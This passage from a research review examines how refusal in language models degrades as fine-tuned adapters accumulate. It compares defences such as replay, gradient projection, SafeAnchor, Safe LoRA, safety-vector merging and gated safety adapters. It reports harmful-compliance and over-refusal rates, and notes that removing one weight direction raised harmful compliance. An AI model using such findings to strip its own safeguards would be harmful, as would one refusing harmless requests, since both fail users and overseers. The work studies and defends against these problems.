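A store of refusals does not need to grow with the number of adapters. The 500 examples would be 9% of the data for the twentieth adapter, as they were for the first. But new skills create new ways to misuse an agent. A store written before the telephone company's agent could issue refunds contains no examples of refusing a fraudulent refund request. After twenty adapters, at three passes per adapter, the model would also have trained on each stored example 60 times. This repetition might increase over-refusal, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured over-refusal only before the first adapter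 and after the third.

Rehearsing every earlier skill as well as refusal becomes expensive. Qiu (2026), in *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, without adapters, on logic, mathematics, code, safety and instruction following in turn. In each stage, the model from the previous stage acted as the teacher on prompts from earlier stages. One version divided seven rehearsal steps per stage among all the earlier subjects, so safety received a single step in the last stage. Another gave every earlier subject seven steps, which over K stages adds up to

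7 · K(K − 1)/2

That is 70 steps for five stages and 1,330 for twenty, compared with about 420 steps of new learning.

The extra rehearsal preserved refusal of harmful prompts, but also over-refusal of harmless ones. With seven steps for each subject, the model gave safe answers to more than 90% of the harmful prompts in one test but answered only 16% to 27% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 71% to 83% under the shared budget. The specialist model used as the teacher for the safety stage answered only 25%, so the extra rehearsal mostly brought the model closer to its teacher's over-refusal. This is weak evidence about long chains because safety was the fourth of five subjects, so only one stage followed it.

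Heavy replay can also harm some skills. *Beyond Retention* (2026) reports that it improved performance on earlier general language tasks but badly damaged code generation. *SuRe* (2025) tests replay on a benchmark of many sequential tasks, but it measures task accuracy, not refusal.

A company that uses distillation also has to choose which model to copy. If it always copies the released model, it keeps training the agent to reproduce behaviour that may be years out of date. If it copies the latest version each time, small losses can build up. For example, if each version kept 98% of the previous version's refusals, only 67% of the original refusals would remain after twenty adapters. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found that refusal can erode when each updated model teaches the next, although their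 teacher also received a cue, such as the word "Excellent", which plain distillation does not use.

Safety rules can also change after release. Suppose the telephone company introduces a reliable voice check and wants its agent to unlock accounts for customers who pass. Replay would keep teaching the old refusals until somebody corrected the stored answers. Distillation is harder to correct because the original model's scores reflect the old rule. The company would have to remove the affected prompts from the store or train a new model for the agent to copy.

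All these methods work only while an adapter is being trained, so they depend on whoever runs the training. *Unforgotten Safety* assumes that customers upload their data and the provider does the training, as in hosted fine-tuning. That doesn't cover someone who downloads an open model and trains an adapter without the developer's store, or an agent that retrains its own model to fix a software fault, as in Irregular's experiment.

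Merging adapters could still weaken refusal even if every adapter's maker uses the store, because each adapter rehearses refusal alone on the original model and some losses may appear only when adapters are combined. In a sequential chain, an adapter trained with the store might repair damage from an unprotected one beneath it, but neither *Unforgotten Safety* nor Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested a chain that mixes protected and unprotected adapters.

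## Can training be kept out of the weights that carry safety?

A company can restrict how each new adapter changes the model instead of having the model rehearse refusals. If refusal depends on a few weight directions, training that avoids those directions should leave it intact. For SafeAnchor, the most complete method of this kind, Guo and colleagues report a safety score of 85.2 after three adapters, compared with 43.6 without protection and 91.4 before training. The main dispute is whether any directions carry only safety. If new skills need the same directions, blocking changes along those directions makes the agent learn less.

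### Projecting the gradient

Suppose a model has two weights and its safety depends only on the first, so that safety lies along (1, 0). The gradient of the billing task is (0.6, 0.8). Gradient projection removes the part along the safety direction, so training keeps only (0, 0.8). In general, if the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the safety subspace, the projected gradient is

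g′ = g − VVᵀg

The model still learns the task, but more slowly. In this example, a small step reduces the task loss 64% as much as the original step would.

Projection doesn't guarantee safety. The directions that matter can change as the weights change, and Springer and colleagues argue that curvature can steer training back into them. AdamW, the usual optimiser, can also undo part of the projection because it rescales the step for each weight separately. For example, if safety lies along (1, 1), a projected gradient of (1, −1) has no effect on it, but halving the second number gives (1, −0.5), which moves the model partly along (1, 1).

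*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) proposes a milder version called SafeGrad. It compares the task gradient with the gradient of a safety loss and projects only when the two conflict (their dot product is negative). It then adds a multiple of the safety gradient. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses projection in reverse, to keep safety training out of directions that carry general ability.

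### Keeping tasks apart does not protect refusal

Some projection methods protect earlier tasks instead of safety. In O-LoRA, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, each new adapter trains with the loss

L = L_task + λ Σᵢ ‖UᵢᵀUₜ‖²

The columns of Uₜ are the directions the new adapter uses, and the sum runs over all earlier adapters i. The penalty is zero only if the new directions are perpendicular to all the old ones.

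After 15 language tasks in a row, a T5-large model trained this way averaged 69.6% accuracy. A model that reused one adapter for every task averaged 1.6%, and one with a separate adapter for each task but no penalty averaged 61.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from using separate adapters.

Das Biswas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ELLA*, argue that strict separation leaves less and less room for new tasks and stops them from building on old ones. ELLA discourages overlap only where earlier adapters made large changes. For each weight, the new change becomes

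ΔW = G / (1 + λE²)

where G is the change that training would otherwise make and E is the size of the total earlier change. With λ = 1, a weight that earlier adapters changed by 3 receives a tenth of its new change, while one they changed by 0.1 receives 99%. On Llama-3.1-8B, ELLA averaged 74.2% after 15 tasks, compared with 66.8% for O-LoRA and 65.9% for ordinary sequential training. After four tasks, O-LoRA did worse than ordinary training (69.5% against 74.9%).

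Neither method accounts for refusal. The model learned to refuse before its first adapter was trained, so no earlier adapter records which directions refusal uses. ELLA could even push updates for new tasks towards those directions, because it favours weights that earlier adapters left alone. In Guo and colleagues' three-domain test, O-LoRA raised the safety score only from 43.6 to 48.7.

*SPACE-LoRA* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) suppresses a new adapter's response to the internal inputs that matter most for old tasks. A company could try treating refusal as the first of those tasks, but the method was designed to prevent forgetting of tasks in general.

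### Safe LoRA corrects an adapter after training

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, estimate the safety directions by subtracting a model's pre-trained weights from its released weights. If V is this difference for one matrix, Safe LoRA calculates

CΔW, where C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

and ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. It replaces the adapter's change ΔW with CΔW wherever the cosine between the two is below a threshold τ. This needs no training data.

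Safe LoRA keeps the part of a change that lies along the safety directions, while gradient projection removes it. If the safety direction is (1, 0), strict projection onto it would turn a change of (0.6, 0.8) into (0.6, 0). Safe LoRA is based on the assumption that moving along the directions of safety training is safe, but projection ignores the sign, so it would also turn (−0.6, 0.8) into (−0.6, 0), which moves directly against safety training.

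The matrix C also changes the size of an update. If V has singular values of 0.4 and 0.3, then ‖V‖ is 0.5 and C multiplies the two directions by 0.32 and 0.18. An update of (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.192, 0.144), which points in almost the same direction but is 24% as long. Safe LoRA may therefore protect a model partly by weakening the adapter.

Hsu and colleagues report good results for single adapters. After training on 100 harmful examples, a corrected Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 1.06 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. They needed to correct about 11% of the layers in Llama-2 and up to 35% in Llama-3.

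Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied the method to their finished chains of code, German and science adapters, correcting each adapter as they merged it. With τ = 0.5, Llama-3's average harmful-compliance rate fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, compared with 5.8% for the original model. Its refusal rate on harmless OR-Bench requests rose from 11.1% to 43.7%, compared with 72.4% originally. Both rates moved slightly more than halfway back to their original values, as we would expect if the correction had only weakened the adapters.

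On Mistral, the same threshold gave no protection. Harmful compliance was 72.4% with it and 69.6% without it. In one Mistral chain, raising τ to 1, which corrects every matrix, lowered the rate from 77.5% to 50.4%, close to the original 52.1%. This may have removed most of what the adapters had learned, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not measure task performance for these models.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested SaLoRA, which keeps an adapter's changes perpendicular to estimated safety features. After training on harmless data with SaLoRA, a 3-billion-parameter Llama refused 99% of harmful requests, up from 82%. An ordinary adapter also raised the refusal rate, to 95%, so SaLoRA had no loss to prevent. When 5% of the training data was harmful, the model still complied with 84–88% of harmful requests with SaLoRA, compared with 94–96% without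 it.

### How SafeAnchor works

SafeAnchor combines projection with distillation, testing and repair. For each new domain, such as medicine or law, it goes through five steps:

1. Estimate the safety subspace from 500 prompts with safe answers, some of them refusals and some helpful. For each answer, the method computes the gradient g of its log-probability with respect to the adapter's weights, then averages the matrices ggᵀ to estimate the Fisher information. It keeps the leading directions that account for 90% of the total sensitivity. In a typical matrix these are about 8 of 131,072.
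2. Project the task gradient at each training step. The full formula is g − (1 − α)VVᵀg, where α is 0 in the layers most sensitive to safety and higher elsewhere. With α = 0.5, the gradient (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.3, 0.8).
3. Penalise differences between the current model's output probabilities on the 500 prompts and those of the model from before this domain.
4. Test the model on 200 harmful requests. If the refusal rate has fallen by more than 5% of its starting value, train for another 200 steps on a mixture of safety and task examples.
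5. Estimate the safety subspace again and merge it with the old one.

The table shows Guo and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Vaccine is a method applied before any adapter training to make a model less sensitive to disturbance. The domain score is the average score on tests of medicine, law and code.

| Method | Safety, three domains | Domain score, three domains | Safety, five domains |
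|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4 | 38.2 | 91.4 |
| No protection | 43.6 | 62.7 | 24.9 |
| O-LoRA | 48.7 | 60.1 | not tested |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 52.1 | 59.4 | not tested |
| Vaccine | 58.9 | 58.6 | not tested |
| Safe LoRA | 61.3 | 57.8 | not tested |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad | 67.4 | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 | 81.6 |

Results were similar on Mistral, where the safety score was 82.6 with SafeAnchor and 39.2 without protection. Guo and colleagues also attacked the Llama models by adding optimised strings of text to harmful requests. The model refused 78.4% of these requests with SafeAnchor, 54.6% with SafeGrad and 31.2% without protection. The attack ran for only 20 steps instead of the usual 500, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

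The size of these gains is uncertain, partly because the combined safety score starts implausibly high and partly because the repair records don't match the final score. Guo and colleagues set the repair threshold at 86.8, which is 95% of the starting score of 91.4. After the code domain, two of the five runs fell below the threshold, and repair raised them to about 89. All five runs should therefore have finished above 86.8, but their reported average is 85.2. The check that triggers repair may measure only refusal, while the final score also covers truthfulness and bias, but it would be a strange coincidence if both measures started at 91.4.

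The comparison with mixed-in safety data may also overstate SafeAnchor's advantage, because replay with a similar share of safety examples almost eliminated harmful compliance in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's chains. Guo and colleagues did not measure over-refusal for any method.

### Which parts of SafeAnchor matter?

Projection accounts for most of the improvement in safety. When Guo and colleagues added the components one at a time, strict projection (α = 0 everywhere) raised the safety score from 43.6 to 79.6 but lowered the domain score from 62.7 to 58.3. Relaxing the projection in less sensitive layers raised them to 82.4 and 60.8. The output penalty then raised safety to 83.7, and testing with repair raised it to 85.2. Without the re-estimation in step 5, the complete method scored 80.1.

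Relaxing the projection raised safety by 2.8 points, more than the variation between runs would explain. This is puzzling because relaxing it lets training move along the safety directions again, which should have lowered safety or left it unchanged. Guo and colleagues give no reason for the gain.

SafeAnchor's adapters also change only the attention matrices. Guo, Chen and colleagues found that full training on harmless examples concentrates the sensitivity of refusal in late MLP modules, the parts of a layer that process each token separately. Adapters often change these modules too, and SafeAnchor's results don't show whether eight directions per matrix would be enough for them.

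### Does any subspace carry only safety?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, argue that safety and general learning use the same directions. They fully fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics, on harmful answers and on a mixture of the two. For each model, they took the leading directions of the difference between the released and pre-trained weights, the same difference that Safe LoRA uses.

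In the first experiment, they kept only the part of each training change that lay along these directions. If the directions carried only safety, this should have preserved the effect of harmful training but not of mathematics training. The leading directions generally preserved more of both effects than the same number of random directions did. In the second experiment, they trained models on data that was 20% harmful, then removed the leading directions from the training change, which lowered harmfulness and mathematical ability together.

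The third experiment measured how much the main directions of weight change from different kinds of training overlapped. The changes from harmful training overlapped most with those from mathematics training, and less with those from the original safety training, which harmful training reverses. In the fourth experiment, the models' activations on two sets of harmful prompts were not consistently more similar to each other than to their activations on mathematics problems.

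The first result differs more between harmful and mathematical training than Ponkshe and colleagues suggest. In Llama-2-7B, the leading quarter of the directions preserved about 36% of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 10% for random directions. For mathematics, the figures were about 40% and 30%. The gap between leading and random directions was also larger for harmful training in the two largest Qwen models. The leading directions seem to matter for both kinds of learning, but more for harmful behaviour.

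The overlap result has another possible explanation. The mathematics and harmful training both started from the same released model and used the same settings, which could make their weight changes similar whatever the content.

Ponkshe and colleagues also looked for a purer safety direction by training pre-trained models only on safe answers. This did little to make the models safe. Llama-2-7B's harmfulness score, for example, fell only from 4.27 to 3.54 out of 5. The resulting weight change may therefore contain little of what makes a released model refuse harmful requests.

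Ma and colleagues provide the main evidence on the other side. Removing the leading direction of their safety subspace from Qwen2.5-7B's weights raised compliance with harmful requests from 20% to 64%. Accuracy fell only from 80% to 79% on school mathematics and from 74% to 73% on general knowledge. They conclude that the subspace carries safety and is largely separate from ability.

Ma and colleagues showed that an existing skill can survive the removal of a direction that refusal needs, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues found that new learning uses the safety directions. SafeAnchor's own results support Ponkshe and colleagues' finding. Unprotected training raised the domain score by 24.5 points, and strictly blocking about 8 of 131,072 directions per matrix reduced that gain by 4.4 points.

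Changes outside a direction that refusal needs can also damage refusal. One of the uncensored models that Ma and colleagues merged into Qwen had almost no overlap with their subspace but still more than doubled harmful compliance. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that some directions control refusal in a particular model, but they dispute that these directions form a stable subspace that a company can protect without affecting anything else.

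Their experiments are therefore the strongest evidence against methods that use the whole difference between released and pre-trained weights. That difference includes changes from learning to follow instructions and hold a conversation. *CSULoRA* (2026), a later method for correcting finished adapters, relies on a similar difference and describes it as a proxy that may be mixed with ordinary learning. The experiments are weaker evidence against SafeAnchor, which finds its directions from the model's sensitivity on safety examples.

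Different safety examples might not lead to the same directions. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, used ten datasets to locate the weights or neurons that matter for safety. Of those selected with any dataset, 28% to 72% were selected with all ten. Excluding the ones that also mattered for harmless requests lowered the range to 14% to 37%. A method that searches inside adapters gave an overlap of 39% on Llama-3-8B and only 1% on Mistral.

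Figures like these can be low even when most of the weights identified from each dataset are shared. If 80% of each dataset's weights were common to all the datasets and the other 20% were unique to it, the shared weights would make up only 29% of the total. The result for Mistral's adapters is too low to be explained this way. Guo and colleagues used the same 500 examples each time they estimated SafeAnchor's subspace, so they did not test whether other examples would give the same directions.

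### Staying close to the original refusal direction

Even if a company could keep the model's internal representation of refusal unchanged, the model might still be unsafe. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado remeasured the refusal direction after training with replay or distillation and calculated its cosine with the original.

| Training | Mistral: cosine | Mistral: harmful compliance | Llama-3: cosine | Llama-3: harmful compliance |
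|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% |
| Replay | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% |
| Distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% |

On Mistral, unprotected training and replay both rotated the direction by a little over 40 degrees, but they had opposite effects on harmful compliance. Distillation rotated it by about 13 degrees, and the model complied with harmful requests nearly as often as before. A company that judged its adapters by this cosine would choose distillation over replay.

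Replay may also have changed how Llama refuses. Removing the measured direction from the activations eliminated 69% of refusals in the original model and 71% after distillation, but only 6% after replay. After replay, refusal may depend on a different direction, several directions, or another layer. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested only one layer in each model, with 60 harmful prompts.

### Could a long chain run out of free directions?

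In a space of 4,096 dimensions, O-LoRA can give completely separate directions to at most 256 rank-16 adapters. That is far more than the 15 tasks in the experiments, but useful directions for new skills could run short long before that limit.

SafeAnchor reserves directions for safety, not for each task. Even if every new adapter added eight directions to the original eight, twenty adapters would bring the total to 168 of 131,072, or 0.13%. In practice, the number stayed at about eight through the first three domains, and the directions rotated gradually, with an average cosine of 0.82 between the first and last subspaces.

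The greater risk may be that SafeAnchor stops protecting some of the original directions. When it merges an old direction with a new one, it keeps the components that account for 90% of their combined variation. If the cosine between the two is above 0.8, it keeps only the direction midway between them. For two directions 26 degrees apart, the merged direction is 13 degrees from each, and later training can move the model slightly along both. Over many merges, these small rotations could leave an important early direction unprotected.

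It is also unclear how SafeAnchor carries directions from one adapter to the next. SafeAnchor describes these directions in terms of the values in A and B, but a new adapter normally starts with new random values in A, so the same change to B has a different effect on the model. The directions could stay as similar as Guo and colleagues report if every adapter started from the same A, but they do not say whether they did this.

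In the five-domain run, the safety score fell by 1.6, 2.7, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.8 points. The losses continued throughout, with no sign of a sudden collapse. At that average rate, the score would be about 52 after twenty adapters. The run cannot show whether free directions were becoming scarce. The clearest sign would be that the model learned finance and science less well than an unprotected model did, but Guo and colleagues do not report separate scores for those two domains.

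## Can safety be added back after training, or kept in an adapter of its own?

Several methods can restore refusal after a model has learned a new skill, without repeating the training. They could help a company that downloads finished adapters, because replay and gradient projection have to be applied during training. But nobody seems to have published a test of these methods on a stack of several skill adapters, where the right strength for the correction probably depends on the number of adapters.

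### What a safety vector is

A safety vector is the weights of a safe model minus those of a less safe version of it:

δ = θ_safe − θ_unsafe

To repair a fine-tuned model, a company adds λδ to its weights, where λ sets the strength of the repair. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024), an early paper on this method, treats the weight change from fine-tuning as a useful shift towards the new task plus an unwanted shift against δ. If δ is (0, 2) and billing training changes two weights by (4, −1), adding half of δ makes the total change (4, 0), which removes the unwanted shift and leaves the useful one intact.

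Real weight changes may not separate so neatly, as the dispute over safety subspaces showed. The vector also depends on which unsafe model the company subtracts, such as the pre-trained model, a copy trained on harmful answers, or a public uncensored copy. *LSSF* (2026) uses a copy trained on harmful answers and keeps only the low-rank part of the difference.

Adding a plain safety vector can make a model less safe. *ENCHTABLE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on specialised versions of Llama-3-8B. The share of unsafe answers to harmful requests fell from 80.2% to 2.0% in a code model but rose from 8.3% to 23.3% in a medical one.

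### Borrowing safety from another model

The simplest repair needs no safety vector. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, blend the fine-tuned model with the original:

θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ_original + λθ_tuned

Blending is the same as running the new adapter at strength λ. After training on conversations between patients and doctors, Llama-3-8B-Instruct carried out 30.1% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 38.9% of those in HEx-PHI. Blending lowered these rates to 0.3% and 4.1%. The best λ was about 0.5 to 0.6, so removing roughly half of the weight change cut harmful compliance by about 90% or more. This would make sense if the model keeps refusing until the damage passes a threshold.

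The medical score stayed at 0.57, but it measures only how closely answers resemble reference answers, and the original model already scored 0.52. The benefit was also much smaller on Gemma-2B, where harmful compliance on AdvBench fell from 4.8% to 4.6%.

MergeAlign, which Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, starts from the pre-trained weights θ and adds two task vectors:

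θ_merged = θ + τ_skill + τ_aligned

Here τ_aligned is the difference between a safety-trained version of the model and θ. The merged medicine and finance models were about as safe as Llama-3-8B-Instruct and lost little of their expertise. In tests on Qwen2.5, a code model also became safer, but a mathematics model became less safe and worse at mathematics. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to weight changes, which could explain why the model got worse at mathematics but not why it became less safe.

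θ + τ_aligned is the safety-trained model, so MergeAlign adds a skill learned elsewhere to that model. This doesn't help the telephone company, which trained its adapters on the released model. Those weights already include the safety training, so adding τ_aligned would apply it twice.

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, change only some of the weight matrices. They first train a safety adapter on 100 to 2,500 examples of safe answers. They then use Safe LoRA's cosine test to find matrices where the skill adapter departs from the estimated safety directions, and replace its change there with

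αΔW_skill + (1 − α)ΔW_safety

After mathematics training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 28.3% of the requests in the DirectHarm test set. SafeMERGE lowered this to 8.8%, compared with 15.1% for Safe LoRA and 12.5% for mixing safety examples into the training data. Accuracy on school mathematics stayed at about 78%. SafeMERGE selects matrices by the direction in which their weights moved. When the researchers selected them by how far the weights had moved instead, accuracy fell to 42.1% and the harmful rate was 17.4%.

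SafeMERGE made the model safer on this test than it was before the mathematics training, when it gave harmful answers 11.3% of the time. The safety adapter may therefore have made the model more likely to refuse requests in general. The main comparison covers general knowledge and instruction following, but not whether the model refuses harmless requests more often.

### Getting the size of the correction right

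EnchTable, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, begins with a safe model of the same architecture and trains a copy of it on harmful answers. During this training, a linear approximation stands in for the model, with the aim of producing a vector that interferes less with other skills. The safety vector δ is the safe model's weights minus the copy's. Before adding it, the method multiplies it by

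β‖τ‖ / ‖δ‖

where τ is the skill's task vector and ‖·‖ is the overall size of a weight change. With β = 0.1, the safety vector becomes a tenth as large as the skill's. The method then shrinks it further in layers where the two overlap.

In the code model, unsafe answers fell from 80.2% to between 1.9% and 4.6%, depending on which layers received the correction. The programming score fell from 67.4% to between 63% and 65%. Without the rescaling, unsafe answers were 80.6% and the programming score did not change, which suggests that the original vector was too small to have any effect. As the vector was made larger, the unsafe rate fell until β reached about 0.12 and then rose again.

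EnchTable also worked on a rank-32 code adapter, where it lowered unsafe answers from 27.3% to 5.1%. Safe LoRA lowered them further, to 2.7%, with a programming score about one point lower.

SubSafe-Merge, by Ma and colleagues, removes part of the skill's weight change instead of adding a correction. It removes the part that lies in the safety subspace, which they estimated from an uncensored model. Merging that uncensored model into Qwen2.5-7B raised harmful compliance to 46%, and SubSafe-Merge reduced it to 18%, close to the rate before merging.

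This was an easy test because almost all of the uncensored model's change lay inside the subspace, so removing that change left a model close to the original Qwen. SubSafe-Merge had little effect on a different uncensored model whose change lay outside the subspace (47% before, 45% after), or on the adapter trained on Alpaca's everyday instructions (28% before, 29% after). The telephone company's harmless adapters are probably more like the Alpaca adapter than an uncensored model.

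*S³LoRA* (Ao, Ehsan and Ramchurn) deletes an adapter's changes to the ten matrices where those changes look most disruptive. It scores each change by its size, how far it lies outside the original matrix's main directions, and how strongly the adapted matrix depends on a few components. For a Llama-2 adapter trained on Alpaca, this reduced harmful compliance from 25.3% to 5.1%. For an adapter trained on planning tasks, deleting the changes to ten matrices lowered the harmful rate from 3.1% to 2.1%, but deleting the changes to twenty lowered it only to 3.0%.

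The methods differ in what a company must have besides the fine-tuned model.

| Method | Other models needed | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Blending | Original model | None |
| MergeAlign | Pre-trained model and a safety-trained version | None |
| SafeMERGE | Pre-trained and safety-trained models | Safety examples |
| EnchTable | Pre-trained and safety-trained models | Harmful questions and answers |
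| SubSafe-Merge | Original model and an uncensored version | None |
| S³LoRA | Original model | None |

### When one weight change is much larger than another

*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* tests whether two safety behaviours can survive in one merged model. The researchers fully fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness, and another to refuse attacks. They then merged the two at equal weight in four ways, including TIES, a combination of DARE and TIES, and SLERP, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line.

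| Model | Harm grades correct | Attacks refused | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to grade harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

Refusal survived in all four merges, but the ability to grade harm did not. Random guessing among four grades would be right about 25% of the time, so the merged models may often have failed to give a grade at all.

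The two weight changes were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, so they did not oppose each other. The researchers instead blame their unequal size, since the refusal change was four to five times as large as the other in every layer. For example, averaging the perpendicular changes (3, 0) and (0, 1) gives (1.5, 0.5), and the first change accounts for 90% of the squared size of the result.

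This explanation fits TIES best, because TIES favours large changes. It fits the plain average less well, because an average keeps exactly half of the harm-grading change, however large the refusal change is. Half strength may be too little for grading to work, or the refusal change may disrupt it. Testing the grading change alone at half strength would help separate these possibilities.

A second experiment also only partly supports the size explanation. The refusal model had been trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading model on about 9,000, so the researchers retrained the refusal model on 9,000. This greatly reduced the number of large weight changes, but grading accuracy was still at most 10.5% in three of the four merges. In the fourth, DARE with TIES, it rose to 20.0%, while refusal of attacks fell to 29.2%.

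### What happens to one safety adapter among ten?

Suppose the telephone company has nine skill adapters and one safety adapter. Averaging all ten leaves the safety adapter at a tenth of its strength. Adding them up keeps it at full strength but moves the model further from its starting point. If the ten changes are perpendicular and each has length 1, their average has a length of about 0.32 and their sum about 3.2.

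Averaging also dilutes the damage from the skill adapters. Suppose that the released model's refusal margin (its score for refusing minus its score for complying) is 2.0 on an account thief's request. Each skill adapter lowers the margin by 0.3, and the safety adapter raises it by 2.0. If these effects simply add, the results are

average: 2.0 − 0.27 + 0.2 = 1.93

sum: 2.0 − 2.7 + 2.0 = 1.3

The model refuses in both cases. With the average, each skill also runs at a tenth of its strength, so the agent may no longer be able to handle billing disputes. With the sum, the skills keep their strength, but the protection fails once enough of them are added. After fourteen skill adapters, the margin is 2.0 − 4.2 + 2.0 = −0.2, and the model complies.

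The company would therefore have to strengthen the safety adapter as the stack grows, and the existing rules may not strengthen it enough. EnchTable scales its safety vector in proportion to the size of the skill's change. Nine perpendicular skill adapters of equal size have a combined size only three times that of one, so the safety vector would triple while the damage in this example grew ninefold.

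SafeMERGE could have the opposite problem. With α = 0.7, which Djuhera and colleagues tested, each corrected matrix receives 30% of the safety adapter. If the company corrected nine skill adapters separately and then added them together, a matrix that failed the test all nine times would receive 2.7 times the full safety adapter. The agent might then refuse many honest customers.

### Switching a safety adapter on only when needed

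A company could instead keep the safety adapter separate and use it only for suspicious requests. *CLEAR* (2026) adds a small network, the gate, that reads the model's internal activations on a prompt and gives a score g between 0 and 1. Each adapted matrix then computes

(W + gΔW_safety)h

for an input h. At g = 0 the original model answers unchanged, and at g = 1 the safety adapter has its full effect. The gate sets g once, before the answer begins, by running the prompt with the safety adapter off. The researchers trained the gate on about 260,000 harmful and harmless prompts, and the adapter only on safe answers to the harmful ones.

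The table compares this method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a safety adapter that is always on.

| Version | Harmful requests carried out | Harmless requests refused | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.3% | 2.8% | 75.1% |
| Adapter always on | 0.0% | 6.4% | 66.7% |
| CLEAR | 0.5% | 4.8% | 73.5% |

CLEAR kept most of the mathematical ability that the permanent adapter destroyed. But Gemma-2-2B refused 9.6% of harmless requests with CLEAR, compared with 4.4% with the permanent adapter.

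CLEAR's gate does not always separate harmful prompts sharply from harmless ones. Its average scores for the two differed by less than 0.1 on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and by 0.24 on the 7-billion-parameter model. So the safety adapter must have been fairly weak on many harmful prompts or active on many harmless ones. Some of CLEAR's benefit may come from running the adapter at reduced strength, which a company could do without a gate.

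The gate can err in two ways. If it gives an honest customer's question a high score, the agent may refuse to help. If it gives a thief's request a low score, the safety adapter stays nearly off, and the agent must rely on whatever refusal remains in the rest of the model. This second error becomes more serious as skill adapters accumulate and weaken that refusal. Suppose the gate misses 5% of harmful requests, and the model without the safety adapter carries out 30% of those. Then 1.5% of all harmful requests get through because of the gate's mistakes. If skill adapters raise the 30% to 70%, the figure becomes 3.5%.

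Skill adapters could also make the gate miss more requests, because they change the activations it reads. The company could avoid this by running the gate on the original model with every adapter off, but this would mean processing each prompt an extra time. The safety adapter would still have to work on a model that differs from the one it was trained with.

Deciding only once per prompt also works poorly for an agent whose task becomes harmful partway through. *SafeRI* (2026), a method for models that accept images, decides at each token whether to switch on its safety adapter, so it can respond to signs of danger that appear only after the model has started answering.

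When the rules change, a company that keeps safety in a separate adapter can update that adapter without retraining the skills. But anyone with access to the weights can also leave the adapter out.

### Has anyone tested these methods on a stack?

None of the main experiments tested these methods on a model that had learned several skills through separate adapters. Farn and colleagues merged three fine-tuned models with the original, but all three had learned the same task from different random seeds. The formula for SubSafe-Merge allows any number of skills, but Ma and colleagues merged one model at a time. Ao and colleagues cite the cumulative effect of several rounds of training as a concern, but they pruned one adapter at a time. *CLEAR* used no skill adapters.

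The closest evidence comes from Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, who tested Safe LoRA on chains of three adapters. The same threshold undid about half of the damage to safety on Llama-3 and none of it on Mistral. Good results with one adapter are therefore weak evidence that a repair will work on a stack.

Researchers could test the newer methods on the same chains by applying the repair after each adapter, then measuring harmful compliance, over-refusal and all the skills learned so far. They should also compare each repair with running the skill adapters at lower strength, since Farn and colleagues showed how much that alone can achieve. A more complicated method is worth using only if it preserves more skill at the same level of safety.

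## How should an agent that keeps changing be tested?

A company should test the complete agent after every update and compare it with both the released model and the previous version. A single test at release, or a separate test of each adapter, misses most of the versions that could run later. Ten adapters that can each be on or off form 1,023 non-empty combinations (2¹⁰ − 1), and a company can train them in 3,628,800 orders (10!). If one safety test takes ten minutes, testing every combination would take about a week of computing, and testing every order would take about 69 years, not counting training time.

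A company that trains ten adapters in sequence stacks them in only one order, so it can test the whole stack after each update. A system that routes requests among adapters is harder to test because each request can activate a different mixture of them. The company can send its test requests through the live router, so that each one runs on the mixture it would normally trigger.

An update to one system can also harm another that nobody has changed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes an imaginary hospital with four separately approved AI systems. One scores patients' risk before surgery, and a routine update makes it more accurate. A second uses those scores to set its alarms for patients recovering on the ward. This second system may now perform worse because the scores no longer mean what they did when its maker tested it.

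### How small losses escape notice

If a model carries out a share p of n harmful test requests, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

For Llama-3-8B's original rate of 5.8% on 240 requests, this margin is 3.0 percentage points. The margin for the difference between two independent measurements is √2 times as large, or about 4.2 points.

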